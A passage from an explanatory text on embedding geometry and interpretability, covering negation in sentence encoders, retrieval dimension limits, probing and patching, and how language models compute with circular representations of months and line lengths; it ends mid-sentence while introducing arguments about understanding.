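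Real models never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen and colleagues explain that two models can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, even when no linear map brings their vectors close together. This is because a large change in the logit of a very improbable token hardly affects the divergence. If the logits are close, however, the vectors must be close to linearly related. In experiments with image models, student models trained to match a teacher model's probabilities often lost concepts that a linear probe could detect in the teacher, while those trained to match its logits kept more of them.

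Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model's cosines are facts about that model, even though other models are possible, but they ask researchers to show that a geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs before attributing it to anything more general. The circle of months partly meets this standard, because it appears both in vectors computed directly from Wikipedia counts and in Gemma 2, which learned from different text with a different objective.

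## What sentence distances leave out

An embedding geometry can be the same in every training run and still leave out things that matter to a reader. The cosine of two sentence vectors adds up hundreds or thousands of products, one per coordinate, so a change in meaning that affects only a few coordinates hardly changes the total. The encoder omits other differences from the vectors entirely. In both cases, sentences that differ in meaning have a high cosine, but in the first case the vectors still contain the difference.

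### Small words that reverse the meaning

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli et al., 2026) uses SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder, to compare a 44-word sentence saying that extra funding for grants "may be available" with two variants. The variant with "may very well be available" had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, and the one with "may not be available" had 0.98, so the denial was closer to the original than the more confident version was. This is one sentence in one encoder, and the denial adds one word to the original while the other variant adds two.

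Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested the problem systematically in general-purpose encoders that score well on MTEB. A program negated the first sentence of each pair in STS-B, turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". Cao then checked whether the original was closer to its negation or to the other sentence in the pair. The negation was closer in 99 percent of pairs that people had rated as nearly unrelated, which is reasonable because the negation is at least about the same thing. But it was also closer in 52 percent of pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, and in about 23 percent of pairs rated above 0.8.

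An invented example with three coordinates shows how this can happen. Suppose the first coordinate stands for topic, the second for affirming or denying, and the third for choice of words. Let "The horse is white" be (3, 0.5, 0), its negation (3, −0.5, 0) and a paraphrase (3, 0.5, 1.5). The original and its negation differ in the second coordinate, but the values there are small and have little effect on the cosine. The original therefore has a cosine of 0.95 with the negation and 0.90 with the paraphrase. If we multiply the second coordinate by 4 in all three vectors, the cosines become 0.38 and 0.92, so the paraphrase is closer.

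Cao's correction does the same with real encoders, where nobody knows in advance which coordinates matter. For each coordinate k, it takes the contribution to the cosine with a paraphrase, subtracts the contribution to the cosine with a negation, and averages the result over training examples. Dividing these averages by the largest one gives v_k, and the coordinate's weight is proportional to

e^(a·v_k),

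where a sets the strength of the correction. Multiplying every vector by these weights changes the cosines and leaves the encoder itself alone. The table gives averages for eight encoders.

| | Original | Re-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the paraphrase over the negation (STS-B) | 77.3% | 81.9% |
| Correlation with human ratings (STS-B) | 86.6 | 85.7 |
| SemAntoNeg, weights from STS-B | 58.6% | 61.0% |
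| SemAntoNeg, weights from 200 of its own examples | 59.2% | 73.7% |

SemAntoNeg is a harder test that combines negation with antonyms. An encoder has to recognise, for instance, that "The soup is not cold" is closer in meaning to "The soup is hot" than "The soup is not hot" is. The encoder chooses from three candidates, so guessing scores 33 percent. Larger encoders don't reliably do well on it. Of three built on language models with billions of parameters, one scored 82 percent before re-weighting, but the other two scored 55 and 59.

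### The vector or the ratings

Re-weighting can't add information to a vector, so the rise from 59 to 74 percent after only 200 examples shows that the cosine caused some of the errors. The remaining errors are harder to interpret, because the encoders may have lost the information or may store it in directions that combine many coordinates, which weighting one coordinate at a time can't isolate.

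SONAR gives some further evidence because its decoder turns vectors back into text. Kersting and colleagues encoded a complaint about terrible food and slow service, and a compliment about excellent food and prompt service. The decoder preserved the verdicts in both. It decoded the midpoint between the two vectors as a sentence about excellent food and slow service. The vectors therefore record these opposite verdicts, though the experiment doesn't test the word "not".

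Cao partly blames the ratings. The STS-B scale starts with whether two sentences share a topic, and a rating of 0.6 means they are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information. A negated sentence might well fit that description, but nobody collected ratings for Cao's machine-made negations. Re-weighting lowered the correlation with the existing ratings by only about one point, so an encoder evidently doesn't have to ignore negation to match them, though there is little penalty for ignoring it.

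The pairs used in contrastive training probably matter more. A passage that answers a question with "no" is still a good search result for that question, so training for search can reward placing a statement and its denial close together. Cao therefore applies the weights only to tasks where negation matters and keeps the original vectors for tasks such as grouping texts by topic.

Kersting and colleagues tested how well sentence distances detect changes in meaning. They had a language model rewrite the second sentence in pairs from US federal regulations to preserve, contradict or distort its meaning. A standard search encoded each pair as one text and compared it with the original regulations by cosine. It could leave about half of the cases undecided, but it still missed 25 percent of the pairs with changed meaning that it classified. A second method encoded the two sentences separately,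 subtracted one vector from the other and compared the differences by cosine, and it missed 7 percent. The comparison is rough because the two methods left different cases undecided, but it suggests that detecting changes in meaning depends heavily on which vectors the cosine compares.

### Word order

Averages of fixed word vectors ignore word order, so "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" get identical vectors, and no weighting or probe can recover who bit whom. A transformer's token vectors keep some of the order, but how much of it reaches the sentence vectors has to be measured for each encoder.

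*Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone et al., 2025) measured the angle between sentence vectors after several kinds of edit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the sentences. The table gives the average angles in degrees, and a smaller angle means a higher cosine.

| | Synonym | Antonym | Negation | Paraphrase | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 18.1 | 27.2 | 38.5 | 42.6 | 19.5 |
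| SimCSE | 9.4 | 21.0 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 15.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.9 | 16.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 27.2 | 38.3 |
| Mistral | 11.2 | 14.9 | 19.7 | 25.9 | 27.9 |
| OLMo | 13.8 | 18.7 | 24.5 | 31.2 | 34.7 |

Models spread their vectors out to different degrees, so distances can be safely compared only within a row. In every row, replacing a word with its antonym moves the sentence further than replacing it with a synonym, so the cosine is sensitive to opposites. But the antonym still moves the sentence less than a paraphrase does, and negation also moves it less than a paraphrase in every model except SimCSE.

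For the two encoders trained to compare sentences, shuffling the words changes a sentence's vector much less than paraphrasing does, partly because two of the four shuffled versions of each sentence move only one or two words. The general language models show the opposite pattern, which Mahajan and colleagues treat as a strength. This is weak evidence that their vectors capture sentence structure, because shuffling can change nearly every token's vector in a GPT-type model whether or not the model represents who did what.

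Zhang, Burian and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Semantic Information in Sentence Embeddings*, studied the direction of such changes in 6,968 Czech sentences. These were 126 originals and their variants of 13 kinds, such as past tense, prohibition and paraphrase. They subtracted each original's vector from its variants' vectors to get the shift each edit caused. They then averaged the shifts of each kind over 80 percent of the sentences and used the averages to predict the vectors of the rest. Prohibitions, possibilities and two changes of tense had recognisable shifts. But simple word counts identified the same four kinds about equally well, so words like "will" may account for most of the result.

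One kind of variant changed the meaning by rearranging the words. "Four members of my family lost their lives" became, in translation, "Four members of my family lost a member". The shifts for this kind were hard to tell apart from those for paraphrases and minimal edits, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that encoders struggle with meaning beyond individual words. But rearranging words changes each sentence's meaning differently, so there is no reason to expect the shifts to share a direction, as there is for the future tense, which changes meaning in much the same way each time. An encoder could therefore record every rearrangement perfectly and still fail this test. A fairer test would be to swap subject and object in many sentences, train a probe to identify who acted on whom with some verbs, and try it on others.

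### Three vectors for one sentence

Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, argue that sentence embeddings can contain linguistic information that cosine similarity doesn't reveal. They took three vectors for each sentence from each of four BERT-family models: the average of its token vectors, the vector of the opening marker, and the vector of one random token. They measured the cosines between these three, then trained linear probes on each type of vector for 216 tasks covering grammar, meaning, discourse and reasoning.

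The table shows the scores on one task, which concerns agreement between determiners and nouns (*this dog* but *these dogs*).

| | Average and marker vectors | Average | Marker | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | dissimilar | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.549 |
| RoBERTa | close | 0.664 | 0.336 | 0.514 |
| DeBERTa | nearly at right angles | 0.974 | 0.898 | 0.678 |
| Electra | nearly at right angles | 0.973 | 0.918 | 0.809 |

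In Electra, the average vector is nearly at right angles to the marker vector and close to the random token's vector, yet its score is much closer to the marker's than to the random token's. This holds across the tasks on word forms, syntax and meaning. In RoBERTa, all three vectors are close together, but their scores differ widely.

The probe may have failed to train on RoBERTa's marker vector, in which case the low scores don't show that the vector lacks information about agreement. The vector scores exactly 0.336 on several agreement tasks. A probe that always gives the same answer would score about 0.33 on a balanced task with two answers, if the score is an F1 averaged over both.

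Nastase and Merlo also tested whether the different types of sentence vector store information in the same way. They used 4,004 English sentences with 14 phrase patterns, differing in the number of prepositional phrases and in whether each phrase was singular or plural. A small network compressed each sentence vector from 768 numbers to five and learned to match it with another sentence of the same pattern. In BERT and Electra, a network trained on one type of vector generalised to the other two. However, earlier work they cite suggests that the vectors hold clues from which the network can assemble the pattern, such as phrase boundaries and grammatical number, rather than representing the whole pattern as one abstraction.

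One network can read the same information from two vectors that are nearly at right angles. Suppose the third coordinate stores a sentence's grammatical number, with 1 for singular and −1 for plural. Let the sentence's average vector be (10, 0, 1), its marker vector (0, 10, 1) and one token's vector (10, 0, 0). The average and marker vectors have a cosine of 0.01, but a probe that reads the third coordinate works on both. The average and token vectors have a cosine of 0.995, although the token's vector doesn't contain the grammatical number.

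This makes the result easy to understand but also limits what follows from it. Nastase and Merlo conclude that the geometry of the space is a poor guide to what sentence vectors share. But they compare two types of vector for the same sentence, while a search engine or a similarity test compares vectors of the same type for two sentences. In the example, a singular sentence (10, 0, 1) and a plural one (10, 0, −1) have a raw cosine of 0.98, which does obscure the difference, but after centring the cosine is −1. Testing the broader claim would require checking whether sentences that are close within one type of vector share more properties than sentences that are far apart.

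Nastase and Merlo excluded encoders tuned for sentence similarity. Contrastive training changes the cosines they found uninformative, so their result may not hold for those encoders. Cao's re-weighting is better evidence about them, because it recovered information about negation from contrastively trained encoders.

### How many combinations fit

A third kind of loss could arise even if an encoder were perfect, because a vector has a fixed number of entries. A typical search system stores one vector per document and returns the documents whose vectors have the highest cosines with the query's. If four documents lie on a circle at north, east, south and west, the two closest to any query on the circle are neighbours, so no query can return north and south together. However the documents are arranged on the circle, queries can return at most four of the six pairs. In three dimensions, all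 six are possible if the documents are the corners of a tetrahedron.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, ask how many dimensions embeddings need for every set of k documents out of n to be the top k for some query. A later version of their proof requires a margin: each document in the set must have a cosine similarity to the query at least 2γ higher than that of every document outside it.

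Take two different sets of k documents, S and T, with their queries u_S and u_T. Some document i is only in S, and some document j is only in T. The first query must prefer i to j by 2γ, and the second must prefer j to i by 2γ. Adding the two conditions gives

(u_S − u_T) · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ.

The document vectors v_i and v_j have length 1, so they are at most 2 apart, and the two queries must therefore be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the queries then don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes in d dimensions gives

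number of possible sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d.

46 documents form 1,035 possible pairs. With γ = 0.1, two dimensions allow at most 11² = 121 sets and three allow at most 1,331, so covering every pair takes at least three dimensions. This lower bound rises with the set size k. For a million documents, it is 12 dimensions for pairs, 52 for sets of ten and 425 for sets of a hundred.

Retrieval may need more dimensions than this in practice. Weller and colleagues adjusted the query and document vectors directly, without an encoder, using a contrastive loss until each query's top two results were its assigned pair of documents. For 100 documents, this took more than 18 dimensions, compared with the bound of 4. Extending their fitted curve, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions could handle all pairs from about 4 million documents, and 4,096 dimensions all pairs from about 250 million.

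### The LIMIT dataset

To test real encoders, they built LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short documents that each list what one person likes. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two people like it. Every query has a different pair as its answer, drawn from the same 46 people, so the queries cover 1,000 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

The encoders, which had between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions, struggled to include even 20 percent of the right documents in their top 100 results. In a small version with only the 46 relevant documents, the best encoder found less than 60 percent of the right ones in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every query correctly when given all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt.

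BM25, an older method that matches keywords, did better than the encoders on the original test, scoring nearly perfectly on the full collection. When Weller and colleagues replaced the names of the liked things in the small version with synonyms, such as *spectacles* for *glasses*, BM25's score fell by 89 percent, compared with 39 percent for the Qwen3 encoder. Synonyms affect the encoders less because their vectors represent something that the two words share.

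A likely cause of these scores is that an encoder has to produce a document's vector before it sees any query, so it would need to keep dozens of unrelated facts about each person separate in case someone asks about one of them. Gemini could read each question alongside the documents. The limit on dimensions can't explain the scores, because Weller and colleagues found that freely adjusted vectors could represent the 46-document version with only 12 dimensions, and the encoders had at least 85 times as many. Unfamiliar material isn't the main cause either, since further training on similar documents, with different things to like, raised the share of right documents in one encoder's top ten from almost zero to only 2.8 percent.

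### Why few dimensions can be enough

In May 2026 a reply appeared from Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*. If any margin will do, however small, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for every set of k documents, whatever the size of the collection. For pairs that is five dimensions. One way to see this is to give each document its own number t and the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). For the documents numbered 10 and 20, let the query's entries be the coefficients of

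−(t − 10)²(t − 20)².

The dot product of this query with document t is then the value of the polynomial at t, which is 0 for the two wanted documents and negative for all others.

This construction's weakness is its tiny margin. Document 11 loses by 81, but once we scale the vectors to length 1, the gap in cosine is only about 0.0000001. Both groups study margins because a tiny change to a document, or rounding its vector to save memory, could spoil the result.

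The number of documents a query must retrieve also limits the margin. Suppose all documents are at right angles to each other and a query points equally towards k of them. Its cosine is 1/√k with each of those k and 0 with the rest, so the gap is 1/√k. Bangachev and colleagues prove that no arrangement, in any number of dimensions, does noticeably better if every set of k documents has to be retrievable from a large collection. For sets of 100, the largest possible gap is therefore about 0.1. Weller and colleagues' figure of 425 dimensions assumes a gap of 0.2, which no number of dimensions could provide.

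Their main theorem is that nearly the best possible margin needs a number of dimensions proportional only to k log n, where k is the number of documents in each answer and n is the number in the collection. Going from a million documents to a billion increases log n by half. A matching lower bound shows that one can't do much better, so there is a limit, but it depends mostly on k. The theorem doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, so an engineer can't use it to work out whether 1,000 dimensions are enough for a particular collection.

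Bangachev and colleagues also repeated the experiment with freely adjusted vectors and got similar results when they used the same loss as Weller and colleagues. They then tried a sigmoid loss, which treats each combination of query and document as a separate match or non-match, as word2vec does with words. The number of dimensions needed for pairs of documents stayed close to five and hardly grew with the collection. The earlier curve, and the estimates for millions of documents based on it, therefore reflect the training method more than the geometry. Neither this experiment nor the theorem involves a real encoder, so the reply explains why low dimensions need not be a barrier but does not explain the LIMIT scores.

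### What one cosine can show

The cosine similarity between two sentences reflects how one encoder, with one pooling method, ranks them. Search engines depend on this ranking, so if it puts "may not be available" next to "may be available", users will get the wrong results whatever else the vectors contain.

A high cosine is much weaker evidence about the model behind the ranking. Scaled to length 1, the vectors of the two funding sentences are still 0.2 apart. An encoder normally gives the same sentence the same vector every time, so this gap isn't random noise. If "not" moves other sentences in a similar direction, a probe can learn to detect it, even though every cosine stays above 0.95. This is impossible only if the two vectors are identical, as they are for the dog and man sentences when fixed word vectors are averaged. Even then, the loss may come from the pooling, because the averaged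 token vectors can still differ, as they do when a transformer reads the two sentences.

Comparing controlled edits to a sentence is more informative than looking at a single similarity score. If replacing a word with its antonym consistently moves the sentence's embedding further than replacing it with a synonym, the encoder distinguishes the two kinds of change, whatever the individual cosines are. This doesn't show whether the model uses that distinction when it produces text.

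## Whether the model computes with the structure found

A model's vectors can contain a clear pattern that plays no part in its answers. GPT-2 arranges the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, in calendar order. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) tested it on questions such as which month comes four months after January. GPT-2 got 10 of 144 month questions and 8 of 49 similar day questions right, while guessing would get about 12 and 7. At least for this task, GPT-2 does not use its circles. Word statistics alone put the months in a circle, so a model can acquire one without ever using it for arithmetic.

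### What a probe can establish

A linear probe on vectors with thousands of dimensions can usually fit meaningless labels as well as real ones. For example, it could map the average vectors of the seven days onto a circle in alphabetical order, so finding them in calendar order is evidence only if the probe would have failed on a scrambled order. Engels and colleagues guarded against this by first reducing the vectors to five principal components, which are too few to fit seven arbitrary positions exactly.

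In 2019, Hewitt and Liang turned this worry into a general test called a control task. They gave each word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict it. These labels have no linguistic content, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 95 percent on parts of speech and 90 percent on random labels, while another scores 94 and 60. The second result is better evidence that the vectors encode parts of speech, although the score on the real task is lower.

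Even a selective probe may misdescribe the form in which a model stores information. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to read the number of characters so far on a line of text from the vectors of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. The probe explained 98.5 percent of the variation, but the vectors for successive counts follow a twisting curve through six dimensions rather than a straight line. The probe had found a direction along which the curve mostly rises.

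### Replacing part of a vector

To test for use, researchers turn to causal interventions. A common one is patching, which copies part of an internal vector from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. If the columns of a matrix R are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and these directions are supposed to carry the information, the new vector is

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o),

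where h_o comes from the original prompt and h_c from the other one. With h_o = (3, 1, 5), h_c = (−2, 4, 0) and the second coordinate as the only direction in R, the result is (3, 4, 5).

Suppose the original prompt asks for two months after April and the other prompt asks for six months after October. If R carries only the starting month, the patched model should answer "December", two months after October. Neither prompt has that answer, so the model can't produce it by copying the other prompt's output.

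Researchers often train R with the model frozen, adjusting it until patching gives the predicted answers, and then test it on other pairs of prompts. This training can still find directions that change the output in a way the model doesn't normally use. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, cite work showing that patching can produce illusory effects, or vectors unlike any the model produces on ordinary text.

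### Moving a day around its circle

Engels and colleagues found the circles of days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping the features of sparse autoencoders. They then tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 day questions and 125 of the 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143.

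Engels and colleagues intervened on the model's vector at the token for the day or month in the question. For days, they fitted a plane in which the days form a circle, moved the vector's position in that plane to the point for a different day, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts. The point on the circle was then the model's only information about which day the question named. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as copying the entire vector from a prompt with the other day.

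The measure of the effect was the logit of the old answer minus the logit of the new one. In layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference for days was −2.58, which makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the old. With the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found, it was −2.01. That plane also worked in layer 6, where the plane fitted to layer 8 had almost no effect, so the autoencoder's plane is less likely to be an accident of fitting.

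When they also tried points inside and outside the circle, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. This is good evidence that later layers read the day from the circle, but it doesn't show what those layers do next. They might rotate the point by two sevenths of a turn to get from Monday to Wednesday, or they might equally look up which of the seven points they received and do the arithmetic in some other way.

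Small transformers trained only on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) compute with circles. Karkada and colleagues mention a suggestion that circular representations help language models answer questions about months efficiently. Rotation was therefore a reasonable guess for how language models answer these questions.

### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this guess on Llama-3.1-8B with months, weekdays and hours of the day. The model's errors are already evidence against the guess. The table gives the model's accuracy, where a cycle is 12 months, 7 days or 24 hours. The last two rows cover all the questions in the second row, with months numbered from January and days from Monday.

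| | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up to one cycle | 82% | 92% | 97% |
| Adding up to two cycles | 65% | 71% | 71% |
| Answer comes before the cycle ends | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Answer wraps round to the start | 55% | 65% | 61% |

Llama does much worse on questions that run past December, such as four months after November, than on questions that stay within the year, such as four months after January. This suggests that it calculates with the months as a sequence that has a beginning and an end, since on a circle both questions would be a third of a turn and equally hard.

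Feucht and colleagues used patching to locate the calculation in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token of the question. When they replaced either the starting month or the number of months to add just before this MLP, the model gave the predicted answer more than 95 percent of the time. Just after the MLP, replacing the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while replacing the answer itself now worked almost every time. They found the same pattern for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums such as "6+8=", although they had trained the directions for each task separately.

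If the tasks share a mechanism, part of a vector patched from one task should work in another. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the vector that carries the answer to "6+8=" and patched it into a question about months. The model should then turn 14 into February. Patches of this kind gave the predicted month, day or hour in at least 40 percent of cases, and for months they did about as well as the unpatched model.

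The reverse experiment is more informative. Patching from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model output 14. Across all month questions, the model output the predicted sum in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, such as 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit when it works with months. The model never output the name of a month. Questions whose sums are 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but patching from them gave different numbers, so at this stage the model had not yet reduced 15 to 3.

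Llama often added correctly even when its final answer was wrong. For example, it fails on "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30 (20 plus 10, since October is the tenth month). Patching from questions it had answered wrongly still gave the right sum in 63 percent of cases, so the error often came later, when the model turned the sum into a month.

### The circles that do the adding

Feucht and colleagues also used Engels and colleagues' method to look for the circle of months. They found it at the starting month's token throughout the network. At the last token, where the addition happens, they couldn't reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer had appeared. They searched only the five leading principal components, so they could have missed a fainter circle, but the patching results don't depend on this search.

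What they found at layer 18 was a set of other circles. A number n has a position on a circle of period T, given by

cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T),

and numbers that leave the same remainder on division by T share a point. Probes trained on ordinary sums recovered such circles for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. The table shows why these can't be the circle of months in disguise.

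| Sum | Month | Remainder by 12 | By 2 | By 5 | By 10 | By 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | February | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | April | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 14 | February | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

A circle of months has period 12 and puts 2 and 14 at the same point. Circles of period 2, 5 and 10 each put 14 at the same point as 4, which would be April. The circle of period 20 separates 4 and 14 by putting them on opposite sides.

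To test whether the model uses these circles for months, Feucht and colleagues used the probes trained on sums to move the vectors for month questions to the points for a different sum. The answers shifted towards the corresponding month, and the method also worked for weekdays and hours. However, they had to place the points ten times as far from the centre as normal, which suggests that other parts of the vector also influence the answer.

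Only 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in the layer's MLP, do most of the adding. Feucht and colleagues selected them by how strongly their outputs point in the directions that patching identified. Zeroing all 28 cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent, while zeroing all the other neurons in the MLP cut it only to 86 percent. Of the 28, 16 also met the selection threshold for months, 15 for weekdays and 25 for hours. One neuron outside the 28 also met it for hours.

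Each neuron multiplies two readings of the incoming vector, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. Multiplication is useful here because of the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b,

which builds the position of a sum from the positions of the numbers added. About 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the starting point and the other mainly from the amount to add. For example, one neuron with period 5 has a first reading that is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five and a second that is active when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. No neuron has the whole answer. The outputs of those with the same period add up to an arrow that points to the right place on that circle. Switching off just the two neurons of period 2 shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours, because the model could no longer tell odd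 sums from even ones so well.

### How the two results fit together

The two studies intervened at different places. Engels and colleagues changed the token for the day or month in the early layers, where the model uses the circle to identify the day or month in the question. Feucht and colleagues changed the last token in the middle layers, where Llama adds two numbers. Both results can be right if the model reads *August* from the circle, turns it into 8, adds 6 and converts 14 to February. The model would then use the visible circle for an input to the addition and circles of other periods for the addition itself. Engels and colleagues made a broader claim when they called their circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks.

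Their studies used different questions, and Feucht and colleagues examined only one model, so Mistral might do the sum in another way. Feucht and colleagues also left out subtraction ("four months before July") and questions about the distance between two months, and they didn't work out how the model turns 14 into February.

Todd and colleagues found that the circles of decimal period, in the form probes find them, are not the whole mechanism. They extended the month questions to sums as high as 96. Llama-3.1-8B answered 36.3 percent of these correctly. They then trained small additions to its weights to move the vectors for the starting month and the amount to add closer to perfect circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. This training never used the right answers, but accuracy rose to 73.3 percent, slightly more than the 71.9 percent from training on the answers.

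But when they copied the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3 percent. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most, so the training had changed something useful outside the planes it targeted. This suggests that a clean circle may not be the complete variable. It doesn't contradict the steering experiment, because the copied planes held the two inputs and not the sum.

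Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" moves the vector slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

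They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the vector for the day halfway to the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the vector by the same amount in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", changed the prediction by one to two hours. In this model the time of day affects the answer through that other direction, and the small movement along the circle is another pattern the model doesn't use. Days take only seven values, so the result may not carry over to continuous quantities such as colour.

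### Counting characters in a line

Some models do compute with the curve that researchers see. Many documents have a fixed maximum line width, and a model predicting their text has to know when the next word won't fit. It receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out the character count. In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, the lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has reached 42, and the next word is *aluminum*. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly predicts a line break.

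To find how many characters remain in a line, the model must compare the current character count with the line width, and the shape of the representation makes this comparison easy. If the model stored both as plain numbers along a straight line, attention would just multiply them, because it compares vectors by dot product. A count of 42 in a line of 50 would then give 2,100, and so would a count of 35 in a line of 60, although 8 characters remain in the first case and 25 in the second.

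Now suppose count i and width k are points on a circle, at angles iθ and kθ. If an attention head first rotates the counts by an angle εθ, the dot product becomes

cos((i + ε − k)θ).

Within one turn, this is largest when k − i = ε, that is, when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line's width. Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this. Before a head's transformation, the cosine between the directions for count and for width was never above about 0.25, so comparing the original vectors would have made the two quantities look nearly unrelated. After the transformation, the cosine reached almost 1 for pairs in which the count was slightly below the width.

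Several heads use different offsets, and their combined output gives a finer estimate of the remaining space than any single head could. Near the end of the network, the remaining space and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary ranked a place with a line break above one without in 91 percent of comparisons.

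The interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional space that holds the count greatly worsened the model's predictions when the next token was a line break, and hardly affected the others. Replacing the count in that space with a different one changed whether the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues also caused errors by changing only the input text. They noticed that the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker in files that record changes to code. Inserting it in the *aluminum* example, without changing the line's length, stopped the model from predicting the break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the disruptive ones mostly came from code. This test required no editing of internal vectors, so the usual doubts about patching don't apply to it.

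Todd and colleagues found a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the three directions that contain it sharply increased line-breaking errors, while removing three random directions had little effect. Training the model only to follow an ideal version of the curve reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while training on the line breaks themselves reduced it to 4.6. As with months, copying the improved curve into the original model made little difference, leaving the error at 12.9.

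### Adding a relation

The parallelograms of word vectors may also have a counterpart in what transformers compute. Merullo and colleagues reported in 2024 that models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters answer some questions about relations by a step much like adding an offset. An MLP adds a vector to the current one to get from *Poland* to *Warsaw*, and makes a similar addition to get from *China* to *Beijing*. They found this step for capital cities, past tenses and capitalisation. It occurred when the model had to recall the answer from training, but not when it could copy it from the prompt. Unlike the analogy test on word vectors, this result concerns an operation the network itself performs.

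### One routine for several tasks

Llama's addition is a stronger case of abstraction than the circle of months. One of the neurons with period 10 responds in the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00. These questions have no common subject or answer, but their sums all end in 3, and the neuron's output contributes to the answer in each case. The routine generalises, because directions found with plain sums also steer the answers about months, and the model uses it, because removing the neurons impairs the addition.

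Comparing the input vectors would not have revealed that the addition uses the months' numbers, from 1 to 12. *December* is next to *January* in the circle of months, and their vectors are correspondingly similar. But in the addition they are 12 and 1, as far apart as two months can be.

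## Whether structure of this kind amounts to understanding

Llama works out "six months after August" with neurons that it also uses for ordinary addition. Whether it understands the question depends on what "understand" means, and people who disagree about language models often define the word differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The researchers may have disagreed about the meaning of "understand" as much as about the models.

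### Three senses of understanding

In the inferential sense, a system understands a word if it draws the right conclusions from sentences that contain it. Someone who understands *corgi* will conclude from "Rex is a corgi" that Rex is a dog. In the referential sense, a system understands the word only if something inside it is about the animals themselves and can be right or wrong about them. In the conscious sense, understanding includes an experience, such as the one people have when a garbled sentence suddenly becomes clear.

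Representing something, drawing valid conclusions about it, and feeling that one understands it can each occur without the others. A fuel gauge represents the level of fuel but draws no conclusions from it. A theorem-proving program draws valid conclusions about "corgis" even if the word is only a label in its input. A reader can feel vividly that she has understood a sentence she has misread.

Geometry bears most directly on the inferential sense, because if a model computes its answers from an arrangement of vectors, the arrangement helps explain the answers. It could also supply part of a case for reference. It is evidence about consciousness only if some theory ties experience to such arrangements, and none of the arguments below relies on such a theory. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that understanding language doesn't require consciousness, in which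 case a model without experience could still understand in the other two senses. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that text-trained models can have representations about the world, but they doubt that this alone would amount to understanding.

### The argument from relations

The best-known argument that the geometry carries meaning comes from Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. It has two premises and a conclusion:

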